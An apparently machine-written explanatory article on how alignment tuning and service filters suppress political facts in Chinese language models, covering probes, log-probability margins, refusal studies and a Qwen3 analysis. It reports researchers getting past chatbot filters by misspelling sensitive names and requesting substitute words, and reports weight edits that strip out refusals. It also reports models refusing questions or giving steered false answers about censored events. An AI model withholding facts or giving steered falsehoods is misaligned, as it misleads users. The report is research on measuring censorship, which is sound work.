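# Suppressed political knowledge in alignment-tuned language models

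## What it means for a model to know a fact it does not state

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train it on a large body of writing and then train it further to behave as they want. Some of the resulting models avoid certain political subjects or give false answers about them, even though the network still holds the facts. Researchers have studied this suppressed political knowledge mostly in Chinese models. The topics that censors in China restrict are well known, and several Chinese companies publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), so anyone can run the models and look inside.

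*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) includes a clear example of a gap between a model's working notes and its final answer. A user asked QwQ-32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba that writes notes before answering, for a summary of what happened in Tiananmen Square. In its notes, the model listed the start of the protests in April 1989, the declaration of martial law in May and the crackdown of 3–4 June, and added that many people died. Its final answer included none of this. The model declined to give a summary, called the topic "highly sensitive and politically complex", and sent the user to other sources. Such refusals were rare for QwQ-32B, and Naseh and colleagues counted only 13 clear ones in 10,030 sensitive prompts.

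Most models that deflect a question leave no such notes. Evidence that they hold the facts has to come from the probabilities they assign to sentences, the numbers they compute internally, or their answers to differently worded prompts.

### Pretraining, tuning and hidden states

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first training stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over enough text, the model acquires factual knowledge as a by-product, because a model that stores nothing about France cannot reliably continue "The capital of France is". Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text but has not been specifically trained to answer or decline questions.

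*Alignment tuning* is all the later training that shapes behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation raises the probability of answers that people preferred over others, and reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of answer that earn a high score. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) names reinforcement learning from human feedback and its direct-optimisation variants as the primary mechanisms. The *tuned model* is the same network as the base model, with altered weights.

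All of these methods act on the model's answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, point out that preference training does not directly supervise a model's internal states, which users never see. Rewarding polite refusals to questions about 1989 teaches the model to refuse politely, but may leave its stored facts about 1989 mostly unchanged.

The model computes those internal states layer by layer. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer updates that vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. A *hidden state* is a token's vector at a given layer. In Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with about eight billion weights, each hidden state has 4,096 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits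 into probabilities. Software picks the next token from those probabilities, and the process starts again.

### Comparing sentences by probability

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product becomes tiny as sentences get longer, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Suppose a model receives the words "In June 1989 soldiers in Beijing" and every word in the invented continuations below is one token.

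| Continuation | Token probabilities | Product | Sum of logs | Average log per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shot protesters | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.10 | −2.30 | −1.15 |
| fed protesters | 0.05, 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.91 | −1.96 |
| shot protesters near the square | 0.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.008 | −4.83 | −0.97 |

The *log-probability margin* is the log-probability of a true sentence minus that of its most probable false alternative. For the two short continuations, it is −2.30 − (−3.91) = +1.61. A positive margin means that the model assigns a higher probability to the true sentence than to the false one, here by a factor of five.

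The longer true continuation scores 0.92 lower than the short falsehood, although it begins with the same two words as the highest-scoring continuation. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, so longer sentences score lower regardless of content. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the result again. That correction is also flawed, since it scores the longer true sentence above the shorter true one, partly because "the" is easy to predict after "near". A fair comparison needs sentences of similar length and style.

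A low probability for one true sentence also means little on its own. One harmless cause, listed in Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, is that the model may spread its probability over many paraphrases, leaving each with a modest share. Comparing the true sentence with a false alternative is more informative. In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, Sanchez (2026) compared, for example, a true sentence about the use of the military against civilians in 1989 with false ones about a patriotic celebration, humanitarian aid and successful negotiations. The base version of Qwen3-8B favoured the truth for most neutrally worded facts and a falsehood for most of the sharper ones. Sanchez summed the token log-probabilities without adjusting for length, so sentence length can affect the margins between true and false sentences.

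Whether a positive margin amounts to knowledge depends on the definition. An older test counts a fact as known if the model fills in a blank correctly, as in "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, note that a model can pass that test and still predict Hamburg when the sentence is reworded. They translate five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for language models. One of the stricter ones requires high confidence in a true proposition, in everything that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it. A censored model that gives the facts of 1989 under one prompt and denies them under another is inconsistent, so this condition would rule out by definition the suppressed knowledge at issue. Experiments on political facts mostly rely on a weaker condition that Fierro and colleagues call belief, which requires high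 confidence in a proposition relative to the alternatives.

### Topic probes and truth probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts one chosen property from a model's hidden state, a list of, say, 4,096 numbers that nobody can interpret by eye. To build one, a researcher runs texts with known labels through the model and saves the hidden state at one layer, often at the last token. A fitting procedure then assigns a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. To apply the probe to a new text, the researcher computes the same weighted sum and checks whether it is above a threshold. None of this changes the language model. The probe's weights define a *direction*, a line in hidden-state space along which the property varies.

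A test of a probe is meaningful only on texts the probe was not trained on. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), for example, trained probes on 80 percent of a set of true and false statements, tested them on the remaining 20 percent, and found the highest accuracy in the middle layers.

A probe learns to detect whatever distinction its labels mark. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained a *topic probe*, which tells whether a text concerns a sensitive subject, on 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 matched controls. It separated the two groups perfectly, but with so few examples, a probe could also fit randomly shuffled labels perfectly. Even a topic probe that passes stricter tests shows only that the model detects the subject. The question "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" is neither true nor false, so a probe can't detect truth in it. A good topic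 probe would label both "Soldiers shot protesters in Beijing in 1989" and "Soldiers fed protesters in Beijing in 1989" as sensitive, though only the first is true. A list of banned words could do the same without containing any information about what happened.

A *truth probe* classifies statements as true or false or, in some versions, as honest or dishonest. The honesty version is trained on a different kind of data. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used pairs of conversations in which the model gives the same answer word for word, such as that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. The user has told the model to give accurate information in one conversation and false information in the other. Since the answers are identical, the probe can only pick up traces of the instruction. It may still work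 on censored answers, but that needs a separate test.

Truth probes have a respectable record. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) traces it from 2023 work by Burns and colleagues and by Azaria and Mitchell to Marks and Tegmark in 2024, who found directions that carried over between topics and sentence structures. The same paper reports that probes generalise markedly less well when judging a statement takes a few steps. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) gives further reasons for doubt. In one study it describes, much of a probe's accuracy came from superficial patterns in the questions. In another, models' hidden states looked just the same when they had retrieved a wrong fact as when they answered correctly. If the same is true of political facts, a model that absorbed an official falsehood during pretraining could have hidden states for it that look like those for a truth,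 and the probe would classify the falsehood as true.

A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Ablation* tests this by subtracting the part of each hidden state that lies along a given direction as the model runs. If this stops the model from refusing, and removing unrelated directions does not, the direction helped cause the refusals.

### Hidden knowledge of ordinary facts

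Output probabilities and probes can score the same candidate answer differently. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to define *hidden knowledge*. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact, as measured by a scoring function, is the fraction of pairs in which the function scores the correct answer higher. External scoring functions may use only the model's output token probabilities, while internal ones may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function ranks the answers better than any external one, by more than chance would explain.

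Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three tuned models, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and added the correct answer where it had not come up. Another language model marked every candidate as right or wrong. The experiment used three external scores: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe, fitted on separate questions so that it could not learn the test answers from its training data.

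One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. There were two correct candidate answers and four incorrect ones, which made eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to rank. Gemma gave "BMW" by far the highest probability, and its answer probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. The "True" score ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight. The expected answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

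Over all models and kinds of fact, the probe beat the best external score by an average of 40 percent in relative terms. For example, if an external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a probe with that advantage would rank 70 percent correctly. The average gain was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. For about 7 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

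None of these facts was political, and nobody had trained the models to conceal record labels, so language models evidently fail to state some of what they represent even without such training. A gap between what a model represents and what it states about Tiananmen is therefore weak evidence of suppression until someone compares it with the gap on neutral facts in the same model, or with the base model's behaviour on the Tiananmen facts.

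The definition is also hard to meet, since the internal score has to beat *every* external one. An experiment can try only a few, and a better one might close the gap. Villuri and colleagues found a similar case in a logic task. A small Qwen3 model had to say whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and it answered YES in all 1,200 trials, half of them wrongly. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the model's logits for YES and NO scored 0.89. Every value lay on the YES side of the cutoff, and moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. This result does not refute Gekhman and colleagues, because checking a deduction is a different task from recalling a massacre, but it does mean that a probe should have to beat the output probabilities as well as the written answer before anyone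 calls a fact hidden. According to Oliver's Notes, "the model knows X" is shorthand for a claim about one particular readout.

### Four explanations for a missing fact

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, studied DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They named three possible sources of its restrictions: the training corpus, fine-tuning, and filtering applied afterwards. Fine-tuning could either destroy a fact or leave it in place but unstated, so there are four possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

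| Explanation | Base model | Tuned model on a researcher's own computer | Company's online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Lacks the fact | Lacks the fact | Lacks the fact |
| Removed by tuning | Holds the fact | Lacks the fact, whatever the method | Lacks the fact |
| Masked by tuning | Holds the fact | Holds the fact but tends not to state it | Tends not to state it |
| Blocked by an outside filter | Holds the fact | States the fact | Returns an error or a substitute answer |

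A model may never have learned a fact because its pretraining text left it out, mentioned it too rarely, or mostly repeated an official version. The direct way to check is to search that text. *LUMOS* (2026) observes that studies of model knowledge rarely do so, whether they test outputs or probe internals. Outsiders cannot do this for most models because the developer has not released the data. Researchers usually test the base model instead. If it can neither produce the fact nor rank it above false alternatives, alignment tuning is probably not the reason the tuned model fails to state it.

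*Removal* means that tuning left nothing to recover. It is hard to establish because a better method might recover a fact that earlier probes and prompts missed. The evidence for removal is stronger when the base model clearly held the fact and many different methods find no trace of it in the tuned model.

In *masking*, the tuned model still represents the fact but does not state it. It may refuse, change the subject, or give a *steered answer*, which follows an approved narrative. The most direct evidence comes from *elicitation*, which means changing the prompt, the sampling or the weights, without supplying the fact, to see whether the model will state it. The fact must not be supplied because a Chinese model trained on an American model's account of 1989 would learn that account, and its later answers would not show what it knew before. Casademunt and colleagues kept the censored subjects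 out of the material they used for elicitation, so the facts that surfaced had to come from the model. Their Qwen3 models also sometimes answered correctly with no intervention. Comparing a model before and after tuning can support masking too. Tam found that a direction for party politics in the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B remained after alignment tuning, while the tuned model's answers became neutral.

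QwQ-32B's transcript is consistent with masking. The dates and the martial law order appeared in its notes, so tuning had not removed them, and the refusal came from a copy of the model running outside Alibaba's chat service. This conclusion applies only to the facts in the notes, since the model might never have learned others, such as the names of the dead.

An outside filter is separate software that inspects the prompt or the answer. When Qiu and colleagues sent 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek's online interface, four returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned an empty reply, all without any reasoning. Such responses don't show what the weights contain. Naseh and colleagues found that companies' web chatbots blocked many prompts that the downloadable versions of the same models, including QwQ-32B, answered. They could not determine how the additional filtering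 layer worked. Running the published weights on one's own computer avoids the company's filter, but this is impossible with a model available only as an online service.

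## Chinese chatbots: missing training data or withheld answers

A Chinese chatbot that gives no account of the 1989 killings may never have learned about them. Censors have deleted reports of protests and dissidents from the Chinese internet for decades, and Chinese companies train their models partly on the text that remains. Chinese law also requires these companies to restrict political content, so they have a reason to suppress facts that their models did learn.

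### Chinese rules on political content

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it offers a service to the public. It must also ensure its training data is lawful, and prevent illegal content by screening outputs and retraining its models. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can fine companies that don't comply or shut them down. In 2024, 238 services completed registration.

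These duties apply to training data, tuning and filters, so we can't infer from the law which of the three caused a missing answer. Pan and Xu quote the regulator as saying that, during a 2025 campaign, the company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources", while two others, 360 and DeepInsight, improved the software that blocks sensitive content.

The Measures do not cover research or applications that provide no service to the public in mainland China. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) found no provision specifically on publishing model weights.

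### 145 questions for nine models

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and a DeepSeek model from 2025. The American ones were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" variant of Llama 2. Pan and Xu asked each model every question in up to 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and English for all models except Ernie Bot, which received only Chinese prompts.

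Pan and Xu counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused none. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even with refusals excluded.

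The results for accuracy were less uniform. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key components of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers failed this test. BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed about 8 percent of the time, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent.

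Some of the inaccurate answers resemble an official line. One Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Another described internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". Another inaccurate answer looks more like a gap in knowledge. A Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu acknowledge that such errors can come from sparse knowledge as well as from filtering.

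### What censored training text would predict

Pan and Xu conclude that training data can't fully explain the Chinese models' refusals. If the models only reflected gaps in Chinese-language text, they should do much better in English, where writers have covered the same events at length. Refusals fell only modestly in English, and the difference between the two languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

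That conclusion holds if the only alternative is that the models passively absorbed the gaps in the Chinese internet, but it does not rule out that developers deliberately selected the training data. A developer that removes "questionable" sources can remove English ones too, which would leave the model without the facts in either language.

American models provide a second check because they also learned Chinese from text shaped by Chinese censors. GPT-4o refused none of the questions in Chinese, so exposure to such text does not by itself make a model refuse, though it may still influence the tone of the answers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ …*, reported on researchers who found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers closer to Beijing's positions when the questions were in Chinese.

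Missing training data should also produce a different kind of failure from withheld answers. A model that knows nothing about a person will often guess, as in the answer about Liu Xiaobo, and has no obvious reason to refuse questions about that person in particular. BaiChuan's 60 percent refusal rate therefore suggests tuning or filtering. This evidence is imperfect because Pan and Xu counted "I do not know" as a refusal, so some refusals could be admissions of ignorance. A model can also learn to refuse questions that mention a certain name without knowing anything else about it.

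Pan and Xu's other main argument comes from 30 less sensitive questions within the set, on subjects such as regulations, historical events and top leaders. The Chinese models refused these far less often, and the gap between them and the American models shrank. This is good evidence that the Chinese models were not just weaker or more timid in general. It is much less persuasive as evidence against explanations based on training data, though Pan and Xu also use it that way. They had confirmed that information on these 30 topics was available on Baidu, a censored search engine. Censored training text would cover the same topics, so a model trained only on such text would also do better on them.

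ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models, and it was the only one tested in a version released before the Measures took effect. Pan and Xu treat this as only suggestive, since ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less often.

Tests of Alibaba's Qwen models fit the missing-text explanation less well. Willison (2024) shared results in which Qwen 2 refused the same questions over 80 percent less often in Chinese than in English, although some of the Chinese replies were nationalist propaganda. For the later Qwen3, the anoni.net community cites tests by SpeechMap, a public research project. Censorship was most thorough in Chinese and also present in English, but it appeared only in some cases in Finnish. Qwen3 seems unlikely to have learned much about Chinese politics from Finnish text. If its Finnish answers were accurate, it probably learned the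 facts from text in other languages and withheld them when asked in those languages.

### Filters between the model and the user

Pan and Xu queried the models through their APIs, the interfaces that companies provide for other software. A filter on such a service can return its own apology, which would count as a refusal by the model. SpeechMap recorded many errors from the API of Qwen-Max, a commercial Alibaba model, and interpreted them as an additional layer of censorship.

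In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues isolated this layer in five Chinese chat services. They wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions and asked each one five times in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese during March 2025. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and each company's server to compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen. The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once.

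| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The totals differ little between English and Chinese, except on Qwen. Filters could therefore explain some of the censorship Pan and Xu observed in English, although Ablove and colleagues tested websites rather than APIs.

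Some blocks happened before the model wrote anything. Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi all rejected "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at this stage every time, in both simplified and traditional Chinese.

In other cases, the model began to answer and the service then removed the text. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen then showed a content warning. The answers that DeepSeek and Qwen cut off were on average nearly as long as their complete ones. These blocks were erratic because they depended on the words the model happened to use. The five services blocked an answer at least once in 349 combinations of service, question and language, but blocked it all five times in only 29 of them.

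When a chatbot's answer appears and then vanishes, the facts in it may have come from a web search, so the answer isn't direct proof that the model itself knew them. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a test of nine models in November 2026 in which text twice appeared on the screen and then disappeared. One question was whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. DeepSeek found 29 search results and opened five pages, including reports on account closures, before it began to summarise them. A summary of those pages would not show which facts are stored in the model's weights.

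Ablove and colleagues also left web search on, but DeepSeek did not use it for 84 percent of the questions that passed its first filter. The service removed about 12 percent of the answers written without a search. Any facts in those answers must have come from the model itself or from the question.

The researchers then tried to get past the filters by misspelling sensitive names in their questions and asking the models to use substitutes for sensitive words in their answers. With enough variations, they got relevant replies to every blocked question, so the filters were often blocking answers the models would otherwise give. The downloadable versions do not have these filters, but some still refuse or give steered answers, and that behaviour must come from the weights.

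### Removing the politics from a prompt

A refusal that comes from the weights could still be a general safety response, because models learn to decline requests that look harmful and political prompts can be inflammatory. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate political refusals from safety refusals by removing the political content.

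They built 3,600 prompts. Half came from tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld, and half from a list of prompts about topics sensitive in China, which they adapted to several other countries. A language model rewrote the material to make its political content explicit. For the depoliticised version, GPT-4o extracted each prompt's topics and inserted them into a fixed question beginning "Can you answer questions about". The table shows the percentage of complete refusals, leaving out irrelevant or nonsensical answers.

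| Model | Original prompts | Depoliticised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 25.8 | 11.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0 | 2.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5 | 7.0 |

Refusals fell sharply in every model. Yadav and colleagues classify the remaining refusals as censorship, on the grounds that a list of topics contains no harmful request. But the new question is quite different from the old one. A model can agree to discuss Tibet and then refuse the actual question about it, so the drop does not show that politics caused the original refusals. The 26.7 percent figure for Llama 3.1 8B is especially unreliable, because 87 percent of that model's answers to the depoliticised prompts were irrelevant or nonsensical.

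The original prompts also complicate the comparison between countries. Yadav and colleagues worded them to set off the models' safeguards, and GPT-4o refused about as many of them as Qwen 2.5 did, although it had refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. Refusal rates evidently depend on the wording as well as the subject, and American models also refuse many political prompts when the wording is provocative enough.

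The model that Yadav and colleagues call DeepSeek R1 is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on R1's outputs. It refused 11.8 percent of the depoliticised prompts, compared with 0.9 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Meta pretrained both models, so the difference probably comes from later training rather than from gaps in a Chinese company's pretraining data. But the prompts covered several countries, so the extra refusals may have little to do with Chinese censorship.

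In a second experiment, Yadav and colleagues altered the models' hidden states instead of the prompts. They fitted a mathematical filter on 150 political prompts and 150 prompts about non-political taboos, then used it to erase the information that separated the two groups. Refusals fell from 63 to 15 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21 to 9 percent for OLMo 7B. This is a better test because the request stays the same, but some of the drop could reflect damage to the models. The same procedure made LlamaGuard 3, a model that screens prompts for safety, stop working altogether. Both chat models were American, so it is unclear whether Chinese models would respond the same way.

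### Chinese models in late 2026

The newest Chinese model Pan and Xu tested dates from 2025, and refusal has since become a poorer guide to censorship. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, which asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions and rated how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions. DeepSeek's latest model refused often. Most other recent Chinese models rarely refused and frequently endorsed the official position instead, which a study that counted only refusals would miss.

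The Chinese models also differed widely. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives.

Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) describes a worse result from the German company Aleph Alpha, which tested models by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. Between 17 and 41 percent of the answers were balanced. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

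Vals AI found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, and that the difference was much larger in Chinese models. Models generally gave answers less favourable to China when told that a US company was using them. Chinese models typically refused less and endorsed official positions less often when run inside software for coding agents. Each model's weights are the same in all these conditions, so a permanent gap in its training data can't explain why its answers change. But Vals AI mixed factual questions with questions of opinion, so some of the changes may come from models adjusting their opinions to their audience rather than hiding facts.

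Qwen has attracted particular attention because so many people use it. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (October 2026), users have downloaded it over 3 billion times, and new research found that it does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Later that month, the company Interpretic AI released figures for Qwen3.8-27B, summarised by the anoni.net community. Interpretic put Pan and Xu's questions to the model in Chinese and had another language model judge the answers. Interpretic counted 113 of the questions as politically sensitive, and the judge marked the answers to 98 of them (87 percent) as censored. After Interpretic edited the model's weights, that number fell to 4.

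Interpretic publishes modified Qwen models, so it has an interest in making the original look heavily censored and its own version look open. It did not name the judging model, say whether people had checked the judgments, or release a paper or code for its edit. By 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication. The 87 percent figure cannot be compared with Pan and Xu's refusal rates, because Pan and Xu searched for set phrases and included less sensitive questions.

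The size of the drop still suggests that much of Qwen's censorship is in the weights, where an edit can remove it. It does not show whether the edit uncovered hidden facts. Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer may be wrong, and a model that has stopped refusing could be making up its answers.

### What answers alone cannot show

*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, distilled from the first (trained on its outputs), correctly answered that evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". If the second model was pretrained before distillation, it could have learned about the camps then, so its answer would not show that the DeepSeek model knew about them.

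Refusals and false answers reveal even less about what a model knows. The model that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist may never have learned who he was, or later training may have removed or masked that knowledge. To tell which happened, researchers need either a base model for comparison, which they have used for Qwen 3.5, or measurements of the probabilities and hidden states behind the answer.

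## Qwen3: true and false sentences compared by probability

Alibaba publishes base versions of several Qwen3 models alongside the tuned ones, so researchers can test what a model learned before alignment tuning. In April 2026, Sanchez used Qwen3 to argue that tuned models assign low probabilities to politically sensitive facts that their hidden states retain. To support this, Sanchez first measured whether the model assigned more probability to true sentences than to false ones, then trained a small add-on network, called an adapter, to reverse the ranking where the false sentence was more probable. Sanchez also cites Frank's probes as evidence that the hidden states retain the facts.

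### Thirty-one facts and their false rivals

Sanchez compiled 31 facts on which official Chinese accounts differ from the historical record. For each fact, Sanchez compares a true sentence with three false ones modelled on official narratives, such as one about a patriotic celebration in 1989. The facts fall into four levels of framing, which Sanchez calls neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative.

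The score for each fact is its log-probability margin:

margin = log P(true) − max[log P(false 1), log P(false 2), log P(false 3)]

A fact passes if its margin is positive, so the true sentence has to beat all three rivals.

One of the Tiananmen facts had a margin of +17.96. The margin is a difference of natural logarithms, so raising e to that power gives the ratio of the two probabilities. The base version of Qwen3-8B therefore gave the true sentence about 63 million times the probability of the most probable false sentence. Another Tiananmen fact had a margin of −17.56, which makes the most probable false sentence about 42 million times as probable as the true one.

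Ratios this large are less impressive than they look because they multiply across tokens. If the two sentences in the first comparison had ten tokens each, an advantage of about sixfold per token would make the true one 63 million times as probable.

### Results by framing

The true sentence ranked first for 14 of the 31 facts, or 45 percent. Ranking the four sentences at random would put the true one first a quarter of the time, so the table also shows how many passes to expect by chance.

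| Framing | Facts | Passes | Passes expected from random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 | 8 | 2.25 |
| Pointed | 9 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Accusatory | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Provocative | 5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| All | 31 | 14 | 7.75 |

For the neutral facts, random ranking would produce eight or more passes out of nine only about once in 9,400 attempts. Qwen3-8B therefore probably learned at least some of these facts in pretraining, which counts against the idea that censored training text left it with no knowledge of Chinese politics.

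The other three levels together have six passes out of 22, close to the 5.5 expected from random ranking. Training that pushed true sentences below the official version should produce fewer passes than chance. These results look more like what a model would produce if its ranking had little to do with truth. The pass rate also doesn't fall steadily as the framing gets sharper, since the accusatory facts did slightly better than the pointed ones.

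The difference between neutral and sharper facts is still too large to attribute to chance. If the 14 passes were distributed at random among the 31 facts, the nine neutral facts would receive eight or more of them about once in 380 tries. Something about the sharper items makes the true sentence less likely to get a higher probability than the false one, but the design leaves several possible explanations.

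### Framing, facts and sentence length

Each level contains different facts. The neutral facts may be better known than the provocative ones, in which case the model would do worse on the provocative ones however politely Sanchez worded them. To separate the effect of wording from that of familiarity, a researcher would have to write the same fact in all four framings, for example from "Soldiers fired on protesters in Beijing in 1989" to "The Chinese government slaughtered its own citizens in 1989", and compare each version with false sentences in a similar tone.

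Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, asked models to answer yes or no to opposing statements about Taiwan. In seven pairs, Ko changed only the name of the state, from "Taiwan" to "the Republic of China (Taiwan)". In simplified Chinese, this moved the average score of a model by the American company NVIDIA by 0.24 on a scale from −1 to +1. A true sentence can therefore become less probable because of its wording, even if the model is not suppressing the fact.

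Sentence length is another possible cause, because Sanchez compared sums of token log-probabilities. Suppose a true sentence has 20 tokens, its best rival has 13, and the model assigns every token a log-probability of −2.5. The sums are −50 and −32.5, so the seven extra tokens alone produce a margin of −17.5, almost exactly that of the failed Tiananmen fact.

*Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts with small adapters, avoids this problem by dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens before subtracting. This would bring the margin in the example above to zero. Whenever possible, its false answers also match the true one in answer type and in the relation they express, so a person's name is compared with other names. A fact that passes on both the summed and the average log-probability is much safer evidence than one that passes only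 on the sum.

Official narratives also repeat stock phrases, and a language model tends to assign familiar wording a higher probability. A true sentence with an unusual verb could therefore receive a lower probability than a false, official-sounding one because of style. This problem would be worst at the accusatory and provocative levels.

In Ko's method, the model reads a statement and answers only yes or no. The score for a pair of opposite statements is the average probability of "yes" for one minus the average for the other, with each average taken over three phrasings of the question. Because the method does not compare the probabilities of whole sentences, a longer statement does not automatically score lower. The subtraction also cancels out any general tendency to say yes.

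Ko included three pairs about 1989 and three control pairs about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. A tuned Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored between +0.92 and +0.94 on the controls, depending on the language and script, and between −0.01 and +0.09 on the 1989 pairs. In traditional Chinese, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.57 for the statement that the army fired on civilians and 0.58 for the denial. The controls show that the model could handle the yes-or-no format. Sanchez's levels would be easier to interpret with similar controls, such as neutral and accusatory sentences about massacres in other countries.

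The yes-or-no method is less suited to finding hidden knowledge, though. Alignment tuning can train a model to give a particular answer to a question about 1989, or to refuse. Sanchez's method doesn't use questions, so it may detect facts that a trained answer conceals.

### The missing comparison with tuned models

Sanchez's main margins come from base models, which haven't yet undergone alignment tuning. Alignment tuning therefore can't explain the negative margins, where a base model prefers an official falsehood. The obvious alternative explanation is pretraining text.

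If a base model's training text repeats the official version of an event often enough, the model assigns that version a high probability. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that government control of the media already influences models' output through their training data in countries around the world. A model trained on an accurate account of an event could still give the official one a higher probability because the official one appeared more often in the training text.

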